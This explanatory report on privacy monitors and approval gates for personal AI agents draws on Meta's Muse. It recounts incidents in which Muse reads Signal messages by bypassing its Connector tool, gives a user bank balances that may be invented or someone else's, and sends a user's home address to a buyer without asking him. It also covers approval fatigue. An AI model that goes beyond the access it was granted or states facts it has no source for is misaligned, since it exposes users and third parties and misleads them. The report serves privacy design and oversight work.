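| Standing permission for all replies | 0 | No |
| Ask before each pickup, and withhold the address until then | 10 | Yes, if Robb read the prompt |
| Ask before giving the address to each new person | 30 | Yes, if Robb read the prompt |
| Ask before every reply | 400 | Only if Robb was still reading the prompts by then |

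The rule about pickups requires one prompt per sale, so Robb would have had to answer one question about the keyboard. It requires fewer prompts than the rule about addresses because the assistant can name the neighbourhood without a prompt when someone is only enquiring.

The rule also causes delays. If the seller is in a meeting, the buyer has to wait and may buy someone else's keyboard. The assistant can reduce this risk by telling the buyer that the seller still has to confirm the time. If the seller doesn't answer, the gate must treat that as a refusal. The prompt should also expire, so that the seller can't approve a 9:15 pickup after that time has passed.

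### Approval fatigue

Ten prompts a month would be manageable, but a personal assistant handles many tasks besides selling keyboards. The day after Muse launched, Kantra (2026), in *Meta wants you to trust Muse*, warned that people who use an agent to avoid busywork will naturally click through its requests without reading them closely. Meta executives acknowledged to Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve requests reflexively.

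Kantra's evidence was that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic reported this figure in its account of how it built auto mode, where it said that approving so many prompts leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of them. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts are probably for routine commands.

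Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers is much better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall suggests that repeated prompts wear people down. But even early in a session, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Many testers may not have read the prompts, or may not have understood the commands. They also had less reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Showing fewer prompts would help, but probably not enough unless the prompts also became easier to judge.

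The study's published totals also show what happened when auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the classifier or the tester could veto a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added very little. If the classifier had let the tester make the final decision on every command it flagged, they would have stopped only 137, or 13.0%. A privacy gate also hands the final decision to a person when it asks the user instead of blocking a disclosure.

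Real users would probably do better than this. A prompt that appears only when a monitor has found a problem should get more attention than one of dozens of routine requests, and "Tell your manager about the chemotherapy?" is easier to understand than a shell command. The study also had no cases where the user knew something the classifier didn't, such as whether Robb would be at home. Still, its results are a good reason not to ask users about clear leaks.

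Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

Robb gave the permission when he first connected Muse to Marketplace, before prompts about his listings could have worn him down, so approval fatigue doesn't explain why he gave it. He never got a prompt about the pickup, so he couldn't have approved one without reading it, as Kantra had worried users would. Fatigue still matters to his case because it gives companies a reason to offer "always allow."

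### Which disclosures should trigger a question

A question is worth asking when the user probably knows something the monitor can't find out. For example, users know whether their sister has already heard about a diagnosis, or whether they mind their landlord knowing they lost their job. The items marked "unsure" in the form-filling study were of this kind.

If the monitor is confident that a message contains a leak, the gate should return the message to the assistant for rewriting. The user doesn't need to decide whether a hiring manager should get a background-check record that nobody asked for. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex works this way and seldom has to involve the user. Personal messages would probably require asking the user more often, but the same approach should avoid many of those questions.

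The gate should also ask about some messages that the monitor considers fine, because the consequences are serious and hard to reverse. Robb's address belongs here. The list could be short:

- giving a home address or the user's current location to someone new;
- agreeing to meet someone or let them into the home;
- sending health, financial or legal information to a recipient who hasn't had it before;
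- accepting a price or terms outside the limits that the user set.

These triggers depend on what the message says, whereas Muse's permissions seem to have depended more on the type of action. EconoTimes notes that Meta describes separate checks for steps such as sending email and making purchases, while Muse already had permission to send Marketplace replies. But "Yes, it's still available" and a message giving the home address are both Marketplace replies, and Muse needed to ask the user only about the second.

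Whether to ask can also depend on who is affected. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to approving each review himself when Claude Code reviews another person's code on his behalf. Similarly, a user could let the assistant manage their own calendar without asking but approve anything it tells people about a friend. The user may remember, for example, that the friend asked for secrecy.

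For some important actions, the gate could notify the user instead of asking, then wait ten minutes before sending the message so that the user can cancel it. This takes less attention than a prompt, because the user can ignore the notice if nothing is wrong. It would suit an email to a regular contact, but not a home address going to a stranger, because a user who doesn't look at their phone for ten minutes hasn't agreed to anything. A notice after the message was sent would also have been of some use to Robb. If Muse had told him when it arranged the pickup, he could have cancelled or gone home, although the buyer would still have had his address.

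The assistant can sometimes combine several questions into a single prompt. If it has drafted five replies that aren't urgent, the user can review them together in the evening. The prompt should still let the user reject each one separately, since a single "approve all" button is easy to click without thinking, just like "always allow".

If the assistant asked the user about every flag, most of the questions would be false alarms, as in the earlier weekly example. Asking only when a case depends on the user's knowledge or has serious consequences should reduce the number of questions, but nobody has tested this policy on a real mailbox. A developer could test it by recording how often users reject or edit what a prompt shows them. If users almost never reject a type of prompt, the developer could consider removing it, unless a mistake would be very harmful.

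### What the prompt should show

A prompt has to let the user judge this disclosure without opening the conversation. "Allow Muse to send messages on Marketplace?" doesn't do this, because it leaves out who will receive the messages and what they will contain. A better prompt for Robb's sale, with an invented buyer and price, would be:

"Send your home address to Dan, who wants to collect the keyboard at 9:15 tonight for $60?"

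The question to the user includes the recipient, the exact data and the reason. It also includes the time, which would have made Robb say no. The choices could be to send the data, suggest another time or refuse.

The user often needs more than a name to know who will receive a message. The prompt about Sam's surgery should identify Priya as a client, because the user may know two people called Priya. A prompt about a group email should list every recipient, including people copied in.

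The prompt should show the data in the exact words that will be sent. A label such as "health information" could mean a dental check-up or a cancer diagnosis, and users might approve one and refuse the other. If the message is long, the prompt can highlight the relevant sentence and keep the rest available below. It should also offer a less revealing version if there is one, such as "Sam isn't available on Thursday". Guo and colleagues found that people often accept one version of a message and reject another, so a yes-or-no question leaves out the answer many of them would give.

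The prompt is more useful if it gives both the purpose of the disclosure, such as collecting the keyboard, and the reason the gate flagged it, such as "Dan hasn't had your address before" or "Sam asked you to keep this private". The prompt should quote Sam's request, because the user may have forgotten it and would otherwise probably approve the email for the same reason they asked the assistant to write it.

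The subject of a prompt also seems to affect how carefully people respond. In Claude Code, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. People often reject a plan because they want a different result, not because it is dangerous, and that must explain some of the difference. Even so, people seem more willing to push back when a prompt describes a decision they care about, such as Dan's visit, than when it asks for permission to send a message.

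Asking the user can itself leak private information. A notification that displays a diagnosis on a locked phone may reveal it to anyone nearby, so the details should appear only after the user unlocks the phone.

### Keeping the assistant out of the prompt

The easiest way to ask is for the assistant to put the question in the chat. However, if the assistant has misunderstood the situation, its question will contain the same misunderstanding. If it believes Robb is at home, it may ask, "Shall I confirm the pickup?" and leave out the time and address. A model trained to be helpful may also describe the action in a way that makes approval sound obvious.

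When the gate asks for approval, it can show the user the recipient, message and attachments directly from the tool call, without passing them through the assistant's model first. Singleton says that Muse's approval prompts work this way. Meta says the design is meant to protect against hidden instructions from attackers, but it should also help with ordinary mistakes, because the user sees what the assistant is about to send rather than the assistant's description of it.

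The user's answer should also bypass the assistant and go directly to the checking system. If the user types "OK" in the chat, the assistant has to work out what the user was agreeing to, and might apply the answer to a later draft. A button linked to one exact message avoids this. If the assistant changes the recipient or the text after the user has approved the message, the checking system should cancel the approval.

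A direct prompt can still be unclear. A tool call may contain only a contact number and the name of a reply template, and if Robb had been asked to approve "pickup reply 2", he couldn't have known that it involved his address. The gate has to fill in the template and look up the contact before it shows the prompt.

The gate also has no information about why the assistant is trying to send something. The gate could supply the facts, and the monitor could write the reason for asking, based on the user's request and the source messages. The assistant's explanation could appear below, labelled as such, for users who want it. Leaving it out would be safer for sensitive data, where a persuasive explanation could do the most harm.

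### How long and how widely an approval lasts

If people get too many prompts, many will find a way to turn them off. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were extremely broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice is nearly the same. About 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

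A privacy gate should therefore offer narrower permissions that are still convenient. Arntz recommends giving an agent only the access its task needs, so a seller who only wants help writing replies shouldn't turn on automatic sending. Of the limits Muse offers, the one-transaction limit would suit Marketplace best because it ties the permission to one buyer. A one-week limit wouldn't have protected Robb, whose problem began within a day.

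For disclosures, a permission should also specify the recipient and the type of information. The table shows how three permissions could be made narrower.

| Broad permission | Narrower permission | When the gate should ask again |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to Marketplace messages | Answer questions about the item and negotiate above the minimum price | Before a pickup or a lower price |
| Email my clinic | Send this clinic what it needs to book this appointment | When the appointment is booked, or if the clinic asks about something unrelated |
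| Tell my sister about my health | Tell my sister about this operation | If the message concerns another condition or another relative |

Writing permissions like these by hand would be tedious, so the gate could suggest a narrow one, already filled in, after the user has approved a few similar messages. It shouldn't widen a permission on its own based on past approvals. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes mistakenly treated approval of one action as consent to a similar one.

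ARIEL's rules would be a more careful way to extend past decisions. Under them, permission to tell someone the user's neighbourhood wouldn't cover the full address, so the gate would prompt the user again.

A standing permission should also stop only the prompts, not the monitor's checks. Claude Code does something similar in auto mode. It keeps users' narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, but suspends any rule broad enough to let dangerous commands skip the classifier until the user leaves auto mode. With a privacy gate built this way, Robb could have kept his permission for Marketplace replies. The monitor would still have read each reply, and the one containing his address would have triggered a question.

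Users shouldn't be able to give standing permission for some disclosures. Anthropic describes a category of actions that its auto mode is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets externally. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A personal assistant could treat password disclosures the same way, since the extra effort makes users much less likely to approve one without thinking.

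It makes sense for approvals to expire when the task they were for ends, and for refusals to last until the user changes them. An outdated approval can cause a leak, whereas an outdated refusal usually causes only an unnecessary question or a delayed message. Robb's instruction never to agree to a pickup without checking is a refusal. The gate should store it as a rule and enforce it on every later message, because the assistant may not follow an instruction that exists only in the chat.

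## Covering what the monitor cannot see and what it learns itself

A monitor that checks outgoing messages runs only when the assistant is about to send one. By then, the assistant may already have read a private conversation, guessed a diagnosis or saved a friend's secret. The assistant can also tell its own user things that the user shouldn't know. Some of the best evidence of these problems comes from Meta employees who used Muse.

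### Signal messages that Muse could read

*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation published on November 18, draws on more than two dozen internal Meta posts about unwanted actions by Muse. Many of the posts came from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds Muse.

One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt messages. The employee said she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague who had also received surprising messages found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

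Reuters reproduced the incident with help from employees of Signal and of the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems. It did so on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, both times bypassing the Connector tool that Meta provides for linking apps. On the phone, it took the text from notifications. On the laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility settings, which help people with disabilities use their computers.

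These tests show that Muse could reach the messages when asked, but not how often it reads them unprompted. Muse could reach them without any failure in Signal's encryption, because a phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and any program with permission to read the display or the notifications can then read the text.

A Meta spokesperson called the examples "isolated incidents" and told Reuters that Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that Meta also said Android users have to opt in to notification access and Mac users have to confirm their choice a second time in the settings. Meta added that employees have different versions of Muse from the public, which might explain why one of them found the permission already on.

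Even if every user opted in, they wouldn't know from the words "allow access to notifications" that an assistant will read their sister's messages. Robb's standing permission for Marketplace replies had a similar problem.

A monitor that checks only outgoing messages would have missed this because Muse sent nothing to another person. Even if it had checked the reminder, the disclosure would have looked appropriate, since it told the user about a message from her own sister. The questionable flow came earlier, when the message went from her phone to Muse. A gate on reading could have stopped it with a fixed rule that the assistant may take data only from apps the user has connected, whatever other permissions it holds.

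### Bank balances of unknown origin

Another employee used Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing. In one of these chats, Muse told him that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance was $5,899.57. He wrote that he had never shared his bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and feared that it was sending him someone else's information. Other staff received messages about childcare requests they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered.

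Meta told Reuters that many of the apparent account mix-ups were hallucinations by the model, and that the company had already dealt with them. According to Ma, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team blamed built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions. He said the hallucinations tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as finances and security, and that Muse had given people updates on their Bitcoin balances.

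This is a plausible explanation, because a model that has to offer an update when it has no news may invent some. But it doesn't rule out a mix-up, since online services sometimes show people one another's data. In March 2023, for example, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" without saying who confirmed them. Paul reports that Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real.

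A monitor couldn't easily tell whether a balance was invented or belonged to a stranger either. Both look the same, and neither appears in the user's own data. To find out, the monitor would have to search other people's accounts, which a well-designed system shouldn't let it do. The assistant's log might not help, because if the fault lay in the servers that run the model for many users at once, the log could show that the assistant never accessed a bank account, just as it would for a hallucination.

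Meta could investigate afterwards, and the message contains enough detail for a fairly good test. There are a million possible balances between $0 and $9,999.99. If ten million people had connected a bank account, and their balances were spread evenly over that range, about ten would match $2,722.58 by chance. The chance that anyone matched both figures would be only about 1 in 100,000. Real balances aren't spread evenly, but finding a customer with both balances at the right banks would be strong evidence of a mix-up. The search would require looking through many users' financial data, so few people should be able to run it. A failed search would prove little if the company had already deleted the relevant records.

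The monitor can stop the message without tracing the figures to their origin. It could require a source in the user's own data for every personal fact the assistant states, and hold back any fact without one. This rule would catch invented facts and mix-ups, but only if the monitor also checks what the assistant tells its user, which many designs treat as safe.

An accurate message to the user can also reach the wrong person. Suppose a couple share a tablet, and the assistant announces on it that an engagement ring has shipped. The monitor would classify this as a user receiving news of their own order, but the person looking at the screen may be the one who wasn't supposed to know. For unprompted messages, the assistant would be safer saying only "You have a delivery update" and waiting for the user to open it.

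### What the assistant infers and remembers

An assistant can also work out private facts nobody has told it. For example, it might see that a user's calendar is blocked every Thursday at four and that their receipts include weekly payments to a counselling centre, and infer that the user is in therapy. If a manager proposes a meeting at that time, the assistant might reply that the user has "a regular health commitment".

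A monitor could flag that phrase, but it might not find a message that contains the fact or identifies who may know it. It would have even less to check if the assistant acted on the inference without mentioning it, perhaps by turning down a demanding project on the user's behalf. The manager could still draw conclusions from a pattern of such refusals. Developers can reduce the risk by telling the assistant not to infer health, religion or sexuality unless the task needs it, but they can't easily enforce this because the inference may never appear in writing.

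The assistant's memory can keep an inference, or a fact from an old conversation, long after the context is lost. Suppose a user asks for help with a kind letter to a friend, Leila, who has had a miscarriage. The assistant saves "Leila: miscarriage in May" to be considerate later. In October, while planning a baby shower with another friend, it suggests seating Leila away from the gifts and explains why. If the monitor sees only the memory entry, it has no record that Leila told one person in confidence.

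One remedy is to have the gate check memory entries when the assistant saves them. Each entry could record who supplied the fact and on what terms, whom it concerns, and when it should expire. The entry about Leila might record that the fact came from a private letter and is for use only in writing to her. The monitor would have those terms in October, even without the letter. This would help only with memory that the gate controls, and Jarin and colleagues found that commercial assistants store more than the memory they show to users.

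### People who never signed up

Neither Leila nor the sister who wrote on Signal chose an assistant. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that people whose friends and relatives use Muse have no way to opt out. They can ask each friend to disconnect it, but they would first have to know who uses it.

Avoiding these assistants is difficult even when few people have one. Suppose someone exchanges messages with 150 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of using an assistant that reads them. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. (People's friends tend to have similar habits, so the true figure would be higher in some circles and lower in others.)

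Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies, raised this problem on December 4. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) says that people who write to someone with a connected agent probably don't know that the agent may read their messages. It also says that several companies had planned to train their AI models on data taken from private messages through such tools, but committed not to after long discussions with the regulator.

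A monitor wouldn't have detected that plan, because it checks what the assistant sends to other people. Training happens inside the company, on data the assistant has already read, so a friend's message could become training data even if the monitor worked perfectly.

A monitor also can't give non-users much control. It might stop the assistant from passing on Leila's news, but it can't show her the entry about her or let her correct it. If she deletes her message from the conversation, the assistant may still have a copy. For services that report deletions, it would be sensible to require the assistant to delete its copy too, and a model wouldn't have to judge when to apply that rule.

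### What the monitor itself reads

Adding a monitor creates another system that reads private data. A monitor can do a better job with access to the whole history, but that access also gives it more private information. In the example of the email about Sam's surgery, the request for secrecy was in an earlier message, so the monitor would need to read that message as well as the email.

#### Where it runs

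The extra exposure depends partly on where the monitor runs.

| Location | Who could read the text during a check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant company's ordinary servers | The company, including any staff with access | Privacy depends on the company's own rules |
| Another company's servers | Both companies | Creates a second copy, and perhaps a second set of logs |
| Confidential computing | Only the approved program, if the hardware works as designed | The program could still keep or send out the text |
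| The user's device | Programs on the device with permission to read it | Needs a smaller model, and can't check anything while the device is off |

A monitor on the company's servers adds little exposure if the assistant already runs there and the monitor keeps no extra records. Muse is one such assistant. KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* repeats Meta's assurances that each user's information stays on that user's virtual computer in the cloud and that Meta's advertising systems don't receive it. But the virtual computer still sends out limited data to run the model, as Sheasha explains, so this separation doesn't completely hide the data from Meta.

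A monitor running on the user's device would not need to send the text it checks to a server. This would improve privacy a lot if the assistant also ran on the device, but only a little if a cloud assistant had already received the same messages. The monitor would have to be small, but Tamber and colleagues' trained models labelled leaks correctly about four times in five, which suggests that a small model can be of some use. A phone could also run a simpler filter before uploading anything, such as one that removes Signal notifications from what it sends to the assistant.

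Confidential computing lets a company run the monitor in the cloud without being able to read what it checks. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so the server's other software and its administrators can't read it. A process called remote attestation lets the user's device confirm which program is running:

1. The processor computes a short code, called a hash, from the program it has loaded.
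2. It signs the hash with a key built into the chip.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the approved program.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the user's data so that only that program can read it.

This protects against a curious employee, but it doesn't improve the monitor's judgements. The hash will still match if the approved program writes every draft to an ordinary log, so someone independent has to inspect the code. The assistant also has to run under the same protection, or the company could read the messages there.

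Meta has promised a confidential version of Muse, but KBY Technologies did not list it among the protections when Muse reached the UK on November 24.

#### What it logs

A monitor's log can be more revealing than the mailbox itself, because the monitor picks out the sensitive messages. In the earlier weekly example, the monitor flagged about 12 of the user's 200 messages. If the log kept the text of each flagged message, it would collect about 600 a year, each with a note explaining why it was private. An employee investigating a fault, or a relative with the user's password, could read them in an evening.

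Without some records, a user can't find out why the gate blocked a message, and a developer can't measure the miss rate. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asked companies for evidence about tamper-evident logs and about keeping sessions separate.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. A common method is to store a hash with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous hash:

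hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash and H is the hash function. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later hash, so anyone who kept a copy of a recent hash can detect the change.

Messages can still be deleted when the company keeps such a log, because the log doesn't have to contain them. Each entry can contain the verdict, the time and a hash c = H(m, r), where m is the message and r is a long random number. The company stores m and r elsewhere and deletes both after, say, 30 days. The log remains intact, but nobody can recover the message from c. If the hash didn't include r, someone could guess a short message, such as "Yes, I'm pregnant", and check whether its hash matched. A user who kept m and r could still prove which message the monitor had checked.

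By default, the log could record only the verdict, the broad type of information and the rule that the monitor applied. Users who report a mistake could choose to share the text with the developer. Relying on these reports would make missed leaks harder to find, since users report only the ones they notice. The developer would therefore also need volunteers who agree to let people label their messages.

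### Limits that need no judgement by a model

The surest way to stop an assistant from leaking a message is to deny it access to the message. Four kinds of limit can do this without relying on a model's judgment.

**Device permissions.** Users can turn off Muse's access to notifications on Android, and to screen recording and accessibility settings on a Mac, but they will lose any features that depend on that access. Signal can also hide the sender and text in its notifications, so software that reads only notifications can't see them. According to Paul, Apple changed its operating system in the week of the Reuters report to give people more control over how agents use their data, after a columnist for *Inc.* accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac.

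An assistant's connections can be narrowed to what its task requires. An assistant that books restaurants may need a calendar but not a mailbox. It may need to know only when the user is busy, in which case the calendar could hide appointment names. An assistant that sees only "busy" on Thursday at four would have much less reason to infer that the user is in therapy.

**Separate accounts.** A user can open an email account for shopping and travel and connect only that one to the assistant. The sibling's message about money would then be out of reach however badly the assistant behaved. This takes some extra work, since the user would have to forward the referral letter to have the assistant book a specialist. Work email also belongs in a separate account, because it contains colleagues' and customers' information. KBY Technologies reports that the BBC's technology editor, who tested Muse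 for a week, kept it away from work accounts.

Users can delete old memories and disconnect apps they no longer need the assistant to use. Few people will remember to do this, so automatic expiry is better. Neither deletion nor expiry can take back a message the assistant has already sent. Jarin and colleagues also found that products disclosed some details even after deletion. Developers should therefore test deletion by asking the assistant about the deleted facts, not just by checking that they have disappeared from the settings page.

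Other companies can also refuse access. Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase won't let agents into customers' accounts and that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site. But a bank that blocks agents may still send its customer a balance alert, which an assistant with access to the phone's notifications could read. The user therefore has to block the assistant's access to both the account and the notifications.

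These limits are too blunt to let the assistant tell a clinic about an illness while keeping it from an employer, because the assistant needs the information to write to the clinic. They are most useful for data the assistant never needs, and they leave the monitor with fewer secrets to protect.

### What regulators ask for

The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), published on launch day, November 24, said the regulator had told Meta beforehand that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public includes people like Leila. Meta also agreed to a voluntary scheme under which the ICO will monitor the technology and users' experience of it. Muse's terms hold users responsible for what the agent does, according to Paul, but the ICO holds Meta responsible for making the product comply with data protection law.

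The ICO also published advice that day. KBY Technologies summarises the steps that the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority recommend to people who use agents or chatbots:

- weigh the benefits against the risk of mistakes, which can grow when an agent acts alone;
- check what the agent can do without asking, and consider starting with its most limited mode;
- find out what each connection lets it read, and whether the permission is for one task or ongoing;
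- start small, and don't connect every account that the app suggests;
- check whether the company uses conversations for training or advertising;
- learn how to edit, delete or turn off the agent's memory;
- think about other people's information before connecting messages, contacts or a calendar.

This advice is sound, and most of it concerns what the agent can reach, which a check on outgoing messages doesn't control. But following it takes users a lot of work. The Meta employee with the Signal reminder didn't recall Muse asking her for access, and she probably knew more about the product than most people. The ICO's demands on companies therefore matter more. It expects them to build in privacy "by design and default" and says it will act against those that rush to market without meaningful controls for users. It plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

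Regulators have made similar demands in other statements. According to KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots*, the ICO announced on December 2 that OpenAI had agreed to a similar scheme for dots. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by four UK regulators, covers how existing law applies to personal agents. Richard Nevinson, an ICO official, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Biometric Update reports that the ICO has also encouraged companies to develop tools for monitoring and auditing agents, so the ICO is likely to welcome privacy monitors in principle.

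#### Data minimisation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose it is used for. UK law has the same rule, known as data minimisation. The rule applies to what a company collects and stores as well as to what it discloses. An assistant that copies a whole mailbox to find one referral letter could therefore break the rule without sending anything to anyone.

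The rule is hard to apply when the purpose is vague. "Find my referral letter" limits the search, but "help me run my life" could make almost any message seem necessary. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that agents with open-ended goals challenge laws that depend on consent and on limiting data to a stated purpose. The data minimiser in AirGapAgent had the same difficulty with vague tasks. A company could partly solve this by treating each errand as a separate purpose and opening only the data that errand needs.

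The GDPR largely exempts purely personal activities, so a user who connects a mailbox usually has no legal duties to the friends who wrote to it. The exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the assistant. Health data and other "special category" data have extra protection, and the Data Protection Commission warns that connecting an agent to services that hold such data creates significant risks. Its December statement deals mainly with training, and the Commission says it will keep assessing other problems with agents.

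Data minimisation applies to the monitor too. Preventing leaks is a good reason for it to read a draft and the few messages the draft's facts came from, but a much weaker reason to search years of email each time the assistant sends a dinner invitation, or to keep a permanent copy of everything it flags. Giving the monitor only the relevant passages, as suggested earlier, would collect less data, provided the company deletes them after the check.

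If another company supplies the monitor, it must also be clear who is responsible for the data. The law puts most of the duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, lists who counts as the controller among the subjects on which the ICO sought evidence for a statutory code. Until the code settles this, the two companies should agree which of them will answer when someone like Leila asks what the monitor has stored about her.
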